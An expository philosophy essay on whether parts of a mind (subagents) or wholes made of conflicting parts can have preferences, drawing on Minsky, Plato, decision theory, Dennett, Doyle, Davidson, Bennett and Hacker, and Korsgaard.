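# Can Subagents, and Agents Made of Subagents, Have Preferences?

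## What it means to say that a part, or a whole made of parts, prefers something

Philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have all described the mind as a collection of parts that behave somewhat like agents. A subagent is a part of a larger system that someone describes as having goals or preferences of its own. A composite agent is a system that someone describes as both an agent and made of subagents. These descriptions are hard to assess because people learn the word "prefers" by applying it to whole persons, and it isn't obvious what would make it true of a part of a person, or of a whole whose parts conflict.

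Marvin Minsky's *From Pain to Suffering* (2005), a draft chapter of a book on emotion, offers a good test case. Minsky recalls trying to work on a technical theory while starting to fall asleep. He imagined that a rival, "Professor Challenger", was about to develop the same technique, and the momentary anger kept him awake and working. Challenger was in fact a close friend in a totally different field, but the two had recently argued. Minsky explains the episode with three parts, which he names Work, Sleep and Anger. Work was attending to one of his main goals when Sleep tried to take control. Work couldn't switch Sleep off directly, so it called up a fantasy that aroused Anger, which held off Sleep. Minsky thinks evolution kept this control indirect because people who could simply turn off sleep or hunger would wear out or starve.

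Did Work prefer that Minsky stay awake, and did Minsky as a whole prefer it? He kept working, which suggests that he as a whole preferred to stay awake. But one could also hold that he had no settled preference that night, and that one part of him overrode another.

### From Plato's soul to Minsky's society

The idea is old. In Plato's *Republic* (*Politeia*), Socrates argues that the soul has parts, using the example of people who are thirsty and yet refuse to drink. Something in the soul urges them to drink, and there is also "a something that forbids" (Perseids translation). One thing can't pull both ways at once in the same respect, so Socrates concludes that there are two, a reasoning part and an appetite. He then adds spirit, the seat of anger, citing Leontius, who badly wanted to look at some corpses, was disgusted with himself, and ended up cursing his own eyes. Leontius's anger opposed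 his appetite, so it can't be another appetite. Anger has much the same role in Minsky's study, where it helps the calculating part resist a bodily urge.

Plato argues from conflict to parts, but conflict shows only that a person has two motives, not that the person contains two things, each with its own motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) separates partial preferences, which rank options in one respect only, from total preferences, which rank them all things considered. An architect may rank designs one way by cost and another way by beauty, and nobody thinks cost is an agent with preferences of its own. Anyone who believes in subagents has to explain how Work and Sleep differ from criteria like these.

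Sigmund Freud proposed the best-known modern model of a divided mind. Minsky reads this three-part model as a battleground between animal instincts and social constraints, in which the rest of the mind looks for compromises and often gets them by subterfuge. He also credits Freud with recognizing early on that no single central process could handle everyday problems.

Minsky's own theory came out of engineering. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, traces it to conversations between Minsky and Seymour Papert at MIT in the early 1970s, after they and their students had built a robot that used cameras and a mechanical hand to copy structures made of children's blocks. No single method worked. The robot could rarely make out a shape by vision alone and also needed knowledge about which objects it was likely to meet. Allen Newell had written in 1962 that a problem solver "should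 be a single personality", carrying one context with it. Minsky and Papert came to think the opposite, and by 1976 they had written an unpublished draft that described "sub-persons" interacting inside the mind.

*The Society of Mind*, the book Minsky eventually wrote alone, is more careful. Minsky's *Prologue* (1986) proposes to "build a mind from many little parts, each mindless by itself". Minsky's *Glossary and Bibliography* (1986) defines an agent as any part or process of the mind simple enough to understand, and an agency as an assembly of parts considered by what it can accomplish as a unit. The same mechanism can therefore be one thing or many, depending on how one looks at it. The glossary also defines a goal without mentioning a person, as a representation of a final state of affairs, held in a mechanism that acts to bring the present state closer to that final state. By that definition,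 a person's agencies can have different goals without the person knowing.

According to MIT Media Lab's *Society of Mind* (2015), a set of course slides on Minsky's theory, an agent whose subordinates stay in conflict grows weaker against its own competitors, until other agents take over. Colleagues would not settle their differences this way. Singh warns against taking the social metaphor too far, since human beings are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are narrow specialists.

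### Rankings and utility functions

A preference compares two states of affairs, unlike a goal, which picks out one. The formal theory starts from weak preference. A person weakly prefers A to B when she thinks A is at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A if she also denies that B is at least as good as A, and she is indifferent if she thinks each is at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions that turn these comparisons into a ranking. Preferences are complete when, for every pair of options, she weakly prefers at least one to the other. They are transitive when, if she weakly prefers A to B and B to C, she also weakly prefers A to C.

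When completeness fails, a person neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Adding a small bonus to one option can distinguish this from indifference. Suppose a tired writer is indifferent between working on and going to bed. If she prefers bed followed by a good breakfast to bed alone, then by transitivity she must also prefer it to working on. If she still has no preference after being promised breakfast, she wasn't indifferent to begin with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences notes that some of these gaps close on reflection, because the person already had a ranking but hadn't noticed it. Others could be resolved in several ways. Some may never be resolved, as when someone cannot say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

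Suppose the writer now has three options: finish tonight (F), nap and then resume (N), or sleep until morning (S). She ranks F above N and N above S. Each option's score is the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself, so F scores 3, N scores 2 and S scores 1. A utility function is any assignment of numbers that, like this one, gives higher numbers to more preferred options.

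The same count works for any finite set of options if the preferences are transitive and complete. If A is at least as good as B, transitivity makes A at least as good as everything that B matches or beats, so A's score cannot be lower. If A is strictly better, its score is higher, because A counts towards its own score but not towards B's. Completeness is needed because any two numbers are either ranked or tied. If the writer neither preferred one of N and S to the other nor considered them equally good, any scores for them would wrongly represent her as doing one or the other.

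These numbers show only the order of the options. Scores of 100, 2 and 1 would work just as well for the writer, so averaging them makes no sense. In the encyclopedia's example, an even chance of options scored 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of options scored 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first.

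### Gambles and money pumps

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) derived more informative numbers from preferences between gambles. Suppose the writer is indifferent between taking the nap for certain and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of finishing tonight and a one-quarter chance of sleeping until morning. If sleeping until morning (S) has utility 0 and finishing tonight (F) has utility 1, the nap has utility 3/4. This is the gamble's expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their chances.

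Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over gambles fit the pattern of maximising expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, requires that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, so no outcome is too terrible to risk if its chance is small enough. The fourth, independence, requires that if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble that yields A with some probability and otherwise C is at least as good as one that yields B with the same probability and otherwise C.

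People often violate independence, even though it sounds harmless. The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. Many people choose $2,400 for certain over a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people also choose a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 over one in which 34 pay $2,400, where the remaining tickets pay nothing. The two problems differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, which is $2,400 in the first and nothing in the second, whichever option one picks. Decision theorists still disagree about whether people should change their choices or theorists should give up the axiom.

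The theorem does not fix the zero or the unit of the scale, so utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 describe the same preferences as 1, 4 and 5. The numbers therefore can't be used to compare one person's utilities with another's. The same would hold within one person. If Work and Sleep each had a utility function, we couldn't tell from the two functions whether Work wanted the finished theory more than Sleep wanted rest.

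The money pump is a separate argument for transitivity. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. She takes A to a dealer, who gives her C for A plus ten cents, then B for C plus ten cents, then A for B plus ten cents. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less, even though she preferred each new stamp to the one she gave up, and the dealer can start again. The argument works only if she keeps paying regardless of what has already happened, and a collector who noticed the pattern might stop.

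Preferences can become circular when different considerations decide different comparisons. A buyer might prefer car A to B for its speed, B to C for its safety, and C to A for its looks. A whole made of parts seems especially prone to this if different parts decide different comparisons. Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, shows that no method of combining rankings can always avoid such circles without giving up some other reasonable-looking condition.

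### Patterns in choice, or states of mind

That leaves open what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices and leaving psychology out. On a choice-based account like his, preferring A to B means that what you choose, or would choose, follows a certain pattern. On a mental-state account, a preference is a state of mind that helps cause the choice, and the choice is evidence of it.

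Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the mental-state account. They argue that scientists normally treat whatever their best theories posit, such as electrons, as real unless they have reason to doubt the theories, and that the best theories of economic decisions posit preferences. They also use an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest who likes big apples politely takes the medium one from a bowl holding a large, a medium and a small, but takes the small one when the bowl holds only the medium and the small. No ranking of apples fits both choices. The guest might have an elaborate ranking of apples-in-contexts, or might simply follow a norm of politeness. Both explanations fit the choices but describe different minds, and Dietrich and List think that wider evidence, such as what the guest reports, could distinguish them.

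The two accounts are less distinct than this suggests. Dietrich and List identify mental states largely by their role, with beliefs representing the world and preferences motivating action. Philosophers call this view functionalism. Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, replies that functionalist hypotheses reduce to claims about which inputs lead to which outputs. Such claims are close to the starting point of the choice-based account.

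Still, the choice of account changes the answer for the whole person. If the writer stays at her desk until two in the morning, unable to decide between work and bed, the choice-based account says she has chosen the desk. Her preferences are automatically complete on this account, because a person always ends up doing something. On the mental-state account, she may have had no preference at all. The accounts can also differ if Work wins on Monday and Sleep wins on Tuesday in relevantly identical circumstances. Her choices reveal no stable strict preference between the two, but she might still have judged the same one better on both nights and failed to act on that judgement on one of them.

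A choice-based account is hard to apply to the parts because only the writer visibly chooses anything. Somebody has to specify Work's options before anyone can look for a pattern in what it selects. Minsky's *Emotion* (1986), the section of *The Society of Mind* that returns to the Challenger episode, suggests one option, using Anger, which it compares to using a stick to reach for something. Both are ways of doing what the agent is already trying to do, and for Work that is "what it's assigned to do". Switching to a new means when the direct one fails is the kind of behaviour that leads people to speak of preferences, but an assignment could be a single fixed target with no ranking behind it.

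Defenders of mental-state accounts disagree about whether a part can have preferences. Some grant preferences to humans and perhaps to higher animals, and hold that machines, plants and institutions only behave as if they had them. On this view, neither one of Minsky's mindless agents nor a committee would have preferences. Functionalists ask whether the best theory of a system's behaviour needs to attribute preferences to it, and a part of a mind could pass that test. The test somewhat resembles Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

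A state inside a part may also belong to the whole. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, argues that evolution equipped many animals, plausibly including some insects, with internal states that represent the expected value of the actions open to them. These states are real causes of behaviour, can be incomplete or inconsistent, and are sub-personal, meaning that they need not be conscious or figure in anyone's reasons. But Spurrett attributes the preferences to the animal. If we found a value signal in some circuit of a rat's brain, that would show that the rat has preferences, but we would need a further argument to show that the circuit has any.

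## The view that parts of a mind have preferences of their own

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's work provides an argument for granting preferences to a circuit in a rat's brain, or to one of Minsky's agents. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he introduced the idea of an intentional system, whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The definition doesn't require the system to be a person or to be conscious, so a part of a person could satisfy it.

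### Wanting as a pattern in behaviour

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, you work out what the thing consists of and apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, you ignore the materials and assume the thing will do what its makers intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, you treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict it will act to get what it wants. This works on people and chess computers, and Dennett extends it to clams, which keep their shells shut until they are "convinced" that the danger has passed.

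On his view, if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of a thing's behaviour, that thing really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover. In Minsky's example of the night at his desk, suppose that treating Work as wanting Minsky awake lets us predict that it will try one tactic after another, first a rival, then a deadline, then the thought of coffee, and that no simpler description of Work predicts as much. Then, on this view, Work wants Minsky awake in the same sense that people want things.

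By 1981, Dennett was arguing against the view that wanting depends on what observers find useful, though he had earlier invited that reading of his work. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes an earlier passage in which Dennett called the intentional stance's success a pragmatic matter, whether or not the object "really" has beliefs. In the 1981 argument, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything on Wall Street from the motions of particles. They foresee exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials to order 500 shares of General Motors, but they miss that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett thinks that only a description in terms of beliefs and desires can capture this pattern. The pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it, so how well the stance works is not up to us, even though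 we choose whether to adopt it.

The same could be true inside a head. If a dozen fantasies would each have kept Minsky awake, someone tracking every neuron might predict which one he had without realizing that any of the others would also have worked.

Dennett also explains why the stance doesn't give everything beliefs and desires. We could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that, and we made up the belief and the desire to fit. We risk doing the same with subagents. Since Minsky stayed awake, we can say that Work was stronger, but if he had fallen asleep, we could have said that Sleep was. To avoid this, somebody has to say beforehand what Work will do, for instance what it will do once the fantasy about Professor Challenger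 stops making Minsky angry.

### Parts made of simpler parts

An old worry about explaining a mind by agents inside it is that the explanation never ends. If a person wants things because a little person in her head wants them, we need a second little person to explain the first, and so on. Philosophers call the little person a homunculus.

Dennett answered this in 1978 by looking at how programmers worked. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, quotes the answer and still thinks it "basically right". A programmer who wants a computer to understand English questions divides the job among subsystems that evaluate, remember or oversee. These are homunculi, but each does less than the whole. The programmer then divides each of them into still less clever ones, until a simple machine can do each remaining job, such as picking the larger of two numbers.

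*An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities* (Johnson, 2009) describes a more detailed example from the philosopher William Lycan. Lycan imagines that a face recogniser contains a viewpoint locator, an analyser, a librarian who searches the memory for a match, and a public relations officer who gets the name spoken aloud. The analyser consists of a projector, which lays a grid over the face, and a scanner, which turns each square into a 0 or a 1. The scanner contains a light meter, which works by photosensitive chemicals. Lycan holds that purpose is a matter of degree and diminishes at lower levels, so the librarian has a fairly rich purpose and the chemicals have hardly any.

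If purpose comes in degrees, preference may too, and then nobody has to name the exact layer at which it ends. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) describes Dennett as applying the intentional stance to the brain itself in this graded way, ascribing ever simpler psychological properties to ever simpler parts. This stops the regress, but it doesn't show that any particular part has preferences, because the librarian could do its job without ranking anything.

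Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, thinks that Dennett and Lycan concede too much by requiring each part's abilities to be different from the whole's and simpler, all the way down to parts with no intelligence. But scientists often ascribe the same activity to a whole and to its parts. Planets and the nuclei of their atoms both rotate, and nobody objects that this leads to a regress, because physicists have equations that determine what counts as rotating. Figdor argues that psychology is acquiring similar equations. For example, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto used data on animals to build a mathematical model of learning and suggested that it might also apply to groups of neurons. Researchers later used it to simulate the activity of real neurons. If Figdor is right, a part that fits the model could have preferences in the full sense.

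Johnson's objection to Lycan is harder for believers in subagents to answer. Breaking an ability down into smaller jobs doesn't guarantee that a separate physical thing does each job. A cell is made of molecules, but "carrier of hereditary information", "gene" and "DNA" can be three descriptions of the same stretch of DNA, not a whole and its parts. "Work" might likewise describe something that much of Minsky's brain was doing that night, rather than a part of it.

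Dennett has since changed his mind about the bottom of the hierarchy, and says that he stopped the regress "at least one step too early". A computer's power supply gives every circuit all the energy it needs, so no circuit has anything to lose. He now thinks that neurons, in contrast, compete for energy and raw materials, and that the winners are those that gain influence in their networks. He doesn't think that neurons are conscious.

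This complicates the picture in which wanting weakens at each lower level. An adder in the 1978 scheme wants nothing, but a neuron, supposedly simpler than Work or Sleep, has something at stake. What the neuron wants is also unrelated to Minsky's theory, since it needs the same fuel whether it is helping him stay awake or fall asleep. So even if the parts of a mind do have preferences, we can't work out what they are by dividing up the person's preferences.

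### Doyle's attitudes as agents

Jon Doyle, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, came to subagents through a practical problem with expert systems, which are programs that store specialist knowledge. Their builders often collected that knowledge from several experts who disagreed. Checking all of it for contradictions could take a great deal of work or even be impossible, so the program had to act while its contents still conflicted. In *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, Doyle (1988) treats people as being in the same position.

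Doyle describes an agent at any moment as a set of attitudes. Some concern one proposition, such as the belief that it is raining. Others, including preferences, compare propositions. Each preference expresses a quasi-order, a transitive ranking that may be incomplete. For example, a preference for sun over rain consists of the pair (rain, sun), with the better one second, and every proposition paired with itself. It doesn't rank snow against fog, or sun against snow.

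To combine several preferences, Doyle pools their strict comparisons and adds whatever follows by transitivity. He does the same with their judgements that two things are equally good. The preferences are consistent if, in the result, nothing is ranked above itself and no two things are both strictly ranked and judged equally good.

Suppose the tired writer has three separate attitudes instead of one ranking. Ambition prefers finishing tonight (F) to napping and then resuming (N), because a nap would break her concentration. Duty prefers N to sleeping until morning (S), because she has promised somebody a draft by breakfast. Caution prefers S to F, because the last all-nighter made her ill. Each attitude is consistent, since it contains only one strict comparison, but it is also incomplete. Ambition, for example, doesn't rank S. But pooling the three puts F above N, N above S and S above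 F, so by transitivity F is better than itself.

Doyle now treats each attitude as a very simple rational agent, whose preferences are just the comparisons that the attitude contains. The writer's problem then has exactly the same form as that of a committee whose members disagree. She has to find an aggregation rule, a procedure for getting from the members' preferences to a choice for the group. One approach is to act on as many of the attitudes as she can without contradiction. In her case that means setting one aside, and the result depends on which:

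| Attitude set aside | Ranking that remains, best first | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | F, N, S | Finishes tonight |
| Ambition | N, S, F | Naps, then resumes |
| Duty | S, F, N | Sleeps until morning |

All three solutions are Pareto optimal in Doyle's sense, because switching from any of them to another means giving up a preference that the first one satisfied, so Pareto optimality doesn't settle which she should choose. Doyle compares the possible ways of choosing to forms of government, each with its own advantages and opponents, and he later worked with Michael Wellman on limits that apply to every such rule. If the writer sets aside a different attitude each night, her friends may invent an elaborate story to make sense of this. Otherwise, in Doyle's words, they will "decide the agent does not know what it thinks".

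Doyle's argument shows that inner conflict and group decision share a mathematical form, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that the members of the group want anything. Ambition, in this example, has no beliefs and does nothing, whereas Work was supposed to have recruited Anger. Ambition is a preference for F over N, so when we call it an agent that prefers F to N, we are attributing a preference to itself. Doyle says openly that he stipulates what the attitudes in his theory mean by the roles they play, and that he uses words like "preference" as basic terms of the theory and not as descriptions. Someone who thinks that only whole persons have preferences could accept all his mathematics and treat the committee as a method of calculation.

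### Parts that recruit and block one another

Singh reviews the mechanisms for this in Minsky's theory. A difference-engine compares the present situation with a desired one and uses K-lines to switch on methods for reducing each difference it finds. K-lines are connections that reactivate a set of agents that worked well together in the past. If Work is a difference-engine and an imaginary rival has kept Minsky awake before, a K-line could bring the rival back to mind. Agents called suppressors stop a harmful action, and others called censors act earlier to stop the thoughts that usually lead to it.

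Minsky also thinks that infants start out with "protospecialists", separate agencies for needs like food and warmth. These are clumsy at first and later borrow skills from agencies that develop after them. Sleep could be a protospecialist. As a mind grows, it adds managers. When two agents disagree, a manager can resolve the conflict by bringing in a third agent that sees the problem differently, instead of averaging their demands. The writer, for example, might realise that she could ask for another day.

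These parts do much more than Doyle's, but whether they prefer anything depends on the details. A difference-engine would rank situations, and not just have a target, if it measured how far each situation was from the target and treated nearer ones as better. Singh points out, however, that there is no single way to compare different representations, so two engines might measure distance in unrelated ways. There is also little evidence that minds work like this. In 2003 Singh knew of few attempts to build much of the theory, so it was mostly a design for a mind whose parts might have preferences.

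Kaj Sotala develops a similar picture in a sequence of essays on the web forum LessWrong, drawing on neuroscience and psychotherapy. Sotala's subagents compete for influence over what a person attends to and does, and some gain influence when her state changes, for example when she is frightened or sexually aroused. Sotala counts even competing habits within one learning system as subagents, which makes subagents easy to find but weakens the claim that they are separate things. Sotala accepts that many apparent subagents could come from one kind of program acting on contradictory beliefs or goals, and has said it isn't clear how to test that possibility against the alternative.

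The sequence draws on Internal Family Systems, a therapy that Richard Schwartz developed in the 1980s. Clients learn to talk to "parts" of themselves, such as "exiles" that carry painful memories and "managers" that try to keep those memories out of mind. Even if clinical trials show that clients get better, that doesn't prove the parts exist. The conversations might help for some other reason, just as writing a letter to a dead parent can help even though the parent will never read it.

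*Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a post from the MATS research training programme, makes more specific claims about behaviour. Its example is Bob, who thinks of himself both as a vegan and as a good family member. Neither preference occupies him all the time. Then his family cooks him chicken for Christmas dinner. Whatever he decides, he acts against one preference and feels guilty. The guilt may lead him to donate to an animal charity if he eats the chicken, or to go out of his way to be grateful if he refuses. The post interprets the guilt as a bid for power by the preference that lost, and so describes preferences as competing subagents.

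This does predict that a defeated preference will influence later, apparently unrelated choices. But a unified Bob would behave the same way. If he cares about both animals and his family and has harmed one of them, he has an ordinary reason to make up for it.

A commenter on the post makes the bolder prediction that short-sighted motives should lose to far-sighted ones in the long run. In the commenter's example, someone with a hangover has a short-sighted motive to party and a far-sighted motive to work. The far-sighted motive has a reason to weaken its rival, for instance by getting the person to swear off drink, and the short-sighted one doesn't care enough about the future to fight back. The commenter admits that plenty of people go on partying for years, and suggests that their motive to party may not be entirely short-sighted. That may be true, but it adjusts the motive after the fact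 to fit what people did, which is the same way we gave the lectern its desires.

### What would stop a thermostat from qualifying

A thermostat switches the boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. We can predict this by saying that the thermostat wants the room to be at 68 degrees. If that is enough for having preferences, then it means little to say that a subagent has them.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who otherwise sides with Dennett, proposes a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). Under his unity condition, we may ascribe wants only when they bring together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A sea animal might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so saying that the animal wants food adds nothing. Another animal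 might get food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Its situations are alike only in that each contains, or closely resembles one that contains, something the animal could do to get food. We can't describe this pattern without mentioning food, so we are entitled to say that the animal wants it.

The thermostat fails because one mechanism explains every case. Bennett points out in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that we can replace all talk of its goal with the statement that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. Minsky's Sleep might fail for the same reason, if all it does is make him drowsier as some signal of fatigue builds up. Work has a better chance of passing because it changed its method when the direct one failed, though a single night is little evidence of a pattern.

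Dennett draws no such line. He is willing to grant the thermostat a handful of beliefs and even fewer desires, but he doubts that they are about temperature, because the same device connected to a water tank would regulate the water level. For its states to be about this room's warmth, it would need more ways of detecting the cold, such as noticing that people are shivering, and more ways of responding, such as shopping around for fuel. He sees no particular point at which such additions make it a real believer. *Desire homuncularism*, an essay on agency and ethical standing, looks for the difference in whether a system has something at stake. That would exclude thermostats and hammers, and might include Dennett's hungry neurons.

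A thermostat also shows no preferences, because it has one target and never has to choose between a room at 60 degrees and a room at 75. To show that Work has preferences, and not just an assignment, we would need to see it give up some of one thing for more of another, perhaps by accepting a short nap to avoid a whole night's sleep.

Dennett's richer thermostat creates a difficulty for his reply to the regress, which was that the parts are less clever than the person. To want Minsky to finish a particular theory, and not just to keep some signal high, Work needs many connections to that theory and many ways of promoting it, so it has to be clever. But the more Work has to understand, the less it helps to explain how Minsky understands anything. Believers in subagents can accept simple parts with crude wants, or follow Figdor and allow sophisticated ones.

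Evidence that a part of a mind has preferences must also come from predicting that part's own behaviour. Dennett insists that we can accept that there is a pattern in a person's behaviour and still doubt that there is a matching pattern in her brain. If describing Minsky in terms of Work and Sleep predicts what he does, that is evidence about Minsky. For evidence about Work, we would have to identify it independently, say as a particular circuit, and show that treating that circuit as wanting something predicts its behaviour better than describing its mechanism does.

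## The view that only the whole person or system has preferences

Even if a laboratory found a circuit for Work that passed that test, Max Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Peter Hacker, a philosopher, would deny that the circuit wants anything. (This Bennett is not the philosopher who proposed the unity condition.) In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they argue that it makes no sense to say that a part of the brain wants something. If they are right, no experiment could support the claim that Work wants Minsky awake.

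### Whether a brain can want anything

*Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* collects examples of neuroscientists who write as if brains had minds. Francis Crick writes that the brain believes things, Colin Blakemore that it knows things, and Antonio Damasio that it makes decisions. Bennett and Hacker call this the mereological fallacy (from the Greek word for "part"), the mistake of ascribing to a part of an animal something that makes sense only when ascribed to the whole animal. Aristotle warned against a similar mistake about the soul. He thought that saying the soul is angry is like saying that it weaves or builds, and that it is better to say that the man is angry.

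After Dennett and John Searle criticised the book, Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, gave the example of an aeroplane, which flies although its engines don't. They accept that some words for sensations apply to parts, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch. But people learn the words for belief and desire by learning which behaviour shows that someone believes or wants something, and parts of a brain don't behave. A small girl who sees the cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it shows that she thinks the cat is there, whereas her prefrontal cortex can't go and look. By the same standard, Minsky could have shown that he wanted to stay awake by getting up to make coffee, but Work could not.

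Dennett agreed that brains don't have full-blown beliefs but suggested that their parts "sort of believe" things, much as a young child sort of believes that her father is a doctor. Bennett and Hacker reply that when someone asks the child where the doctor is, she can point to her father's office and say that he is in there. She therefore passes some of the ordinary tests for believing it, while a piece of cortex passes none. They add that one could just as well call a brain a "sort of" ocean because it has waves. They also ask whether a sort-of desire would give the part a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

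The ocean joke is weaker than it looks, because Dennett only wants to extend words like "believe" where doing so helps us predict and explain, and nobody predicts anything about a brain by thinking about tides. Bennett and Hacker also concede that scientists could adopt a secondary use of "conscious", applying it to a brain whenever its state accompanies the person's being conscious, though they see no advantage in this. If scientists could do the same with "wants", the disagreement is about whether the new use would explain anything, which experiments can help answer.

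Carrie Figdor, who defends literally ascribing psychological states to parts, argues in *The Nonsense View* that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by their own standards. She also observes that neuroscientists who know of the criticism don't endorse it. This matters more here than in most disputes because Bennett and Hacker accuse neuroscientists of breaking the rules for using a word, and those rules come from how competent speakers use it.

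The argument therefore doesn't show that talk of subagents is nonsense, but believers in subagents should still have to say what a part could do that would show it wanted one thing more than another. Most candidates inside a head can do very little. A brain hemisphere that can point with a hand is a better candidate, which is one reason philosophers have taken such an interest in split-brain patients.

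### Davidson's divided mind

Donald Davidson had a different reason to be wary of small agents. In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he argues that no one can have a belief or desire without having many others. We can't credit someone with the thought that a piece of ice is melting unless she also has many true beliefs about ice, water and cold, and each of those depends on others. This view, called holism, counts against very simple subagents having preferences. Ambition, in the example based on Doyle's theory, contained only a comparison between finishing tonight and napping first. It had no other attitudes that could make this a comparison about finishing a piece of writing. Work would need beliefs about theories, rivals and the effect of anger on a sleepy man, and those would require so many others that Work would have nearly as many attitudes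 as Minsky himself.

Yet Davidson also thinks we have to divide the mind, because otherwise we can't explain irrationality. In an example he borrows from Freud, a man walking in a park trips on a branch, decides it could hurt somebody, and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home he realises the branch may be sticking out of the hedge and still be dangerous, so he gets off, goes back and returns it to the path. He has a reason for everything he does after tripping, which for Davidson means a desire and a belief that together count in favour of the action and cause it.

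Suppose that on the tram he weighed the danger against the time and trouble of going back, judged that all things considered he should stay on, and went back anyway. He had a reason to go back, but we still need to explain why he acted against his own judgment when he also accepts the principle that one should do what one judges best.

Socrates held that nobody knowingly acts like this. A popular alternative is that passion overpowers the will, as when Medea begs her own hand not to kill her children, but that would mean the man didn't go back intentionally, and he plainly did. Davidson argues that the desire to move the branch had two effects. The man first weighed it against his other reasons and judged them stronger. The desire then caused him to ignore his principle of doing what he judged best. It was a mental cause of his ignoring the principle but not a reason for it, because wanting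 to move a branch is not an argument against the principle.

One person's mental state often causes another person's without being a reason for it. For example, a gardener who wants a neighbour to come in grows a beautiful flower, and the neighbour comes in to look at it. The gardener's wish caused the neighbour's curiosity, but it wasn't the neighbour's reason for anything, and the neighbour may not have known about it. Davidson proposes that a single mind also contains partly separate structures, each more consistent than the whole, which can affect one another in this way. He places the boundary between two structures where one mental state causes another without being a reason for it.

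Davidson denies that this requires "a little agent in the division". The structures consist of the person's own thoughts and feelings, and they can overlap. Ordinary conflict doesn't require separate structures. To weigh work against bed, the tired writer has to bring both considerations together, so they must belong to the same structure. Davidson needs a division only if she judges that bed would be better and goes on typing, and it would separate her judgment from whatever kept her typing, rather than Work from Sleep.

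The philosopher John Heil objected that Davidson's picture of a divided mind becomes implausible once we spell out the metaphor, and that other models can explain irrationality without dividing the mind. Amen defends Davidson on both points in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*. Davidson himself mentions a harder case, though he doesn't treat it as a problem for his boundaries. Someone who remembers a name by humming a tune has a mental cause that isn't a reason for its effect, but she isn't being irrational. If there is a boundary wherever a mental cause isn't a reason for its effect, then humming the tune divides her mind too, and we learn very little from finding a boundary.

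Believers in subagents can also ask what Davidson's structures lack that agents have. Each structure has interlocking beliefs and desires that combine to produce further effects, as they do in intentional action. Anyone who accepts Dennett's intentional stance will think this is most of what it takes to be an agent. Davidson's best answer is probably that the structures overlap. The writer's belief that somebody expects a draft by breakfast may support both her verdict and her defiance of it, but it is a single belief, whereas two people who agree about a deadline have a belief each. When structures share a belief like this, it is hard to attribute it to anyone but the writer. This answer wouldn't work for a mind whose parts kept separate stores of information.

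### Korsgaard on acting as one

Christine Korsgaard thinks that people are unified because they have to act. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, she asks us to imagine that the two halves of someone's brain disagree about what to do and that each sends its own orders to the limbs. The body tries to do two things at once, and neither half gets its way. Because the halves share one body, they must settle on something. Deliberation also requires a kind of unity. A person deciding what to do thinks of herself as something over and above her desires, with reasons for acting on one of them, rather than waiting to see which desire wins. She may or may not count a desire's strength as such a reason.

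Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (2008) contrasts two accounts of how reason and passion relate. In the Combat Model, which she attributes to Hume, they fight for control. In the Constitutional Model, which she finds in Plato and Kant, they have different jobs, like the branches of a government, and a movement is a person's action only if it comes from the person as a whole. Michael Garnett's review of her work, *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (2011), illustrates the idea with a demand that Iran stop developing nuclear technology. A Canadian pundit who makes this demand is giving a personal opinion, but when the foreign minister makes it, Canada has made it, because the country's constitution gives the minister that role. Similarly, if fatigue had simply closed Minsky's eyes, that would have been something that happened to him, whereas deciding that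 he needed the rest and going to bed would have been his action.

On this account, when a person's parts push her in different directions, she forms a preference by settling the conflict in a way she regards as her own. The conflict alone doesn't give her one, and the pushes don't count as anyone's choice.

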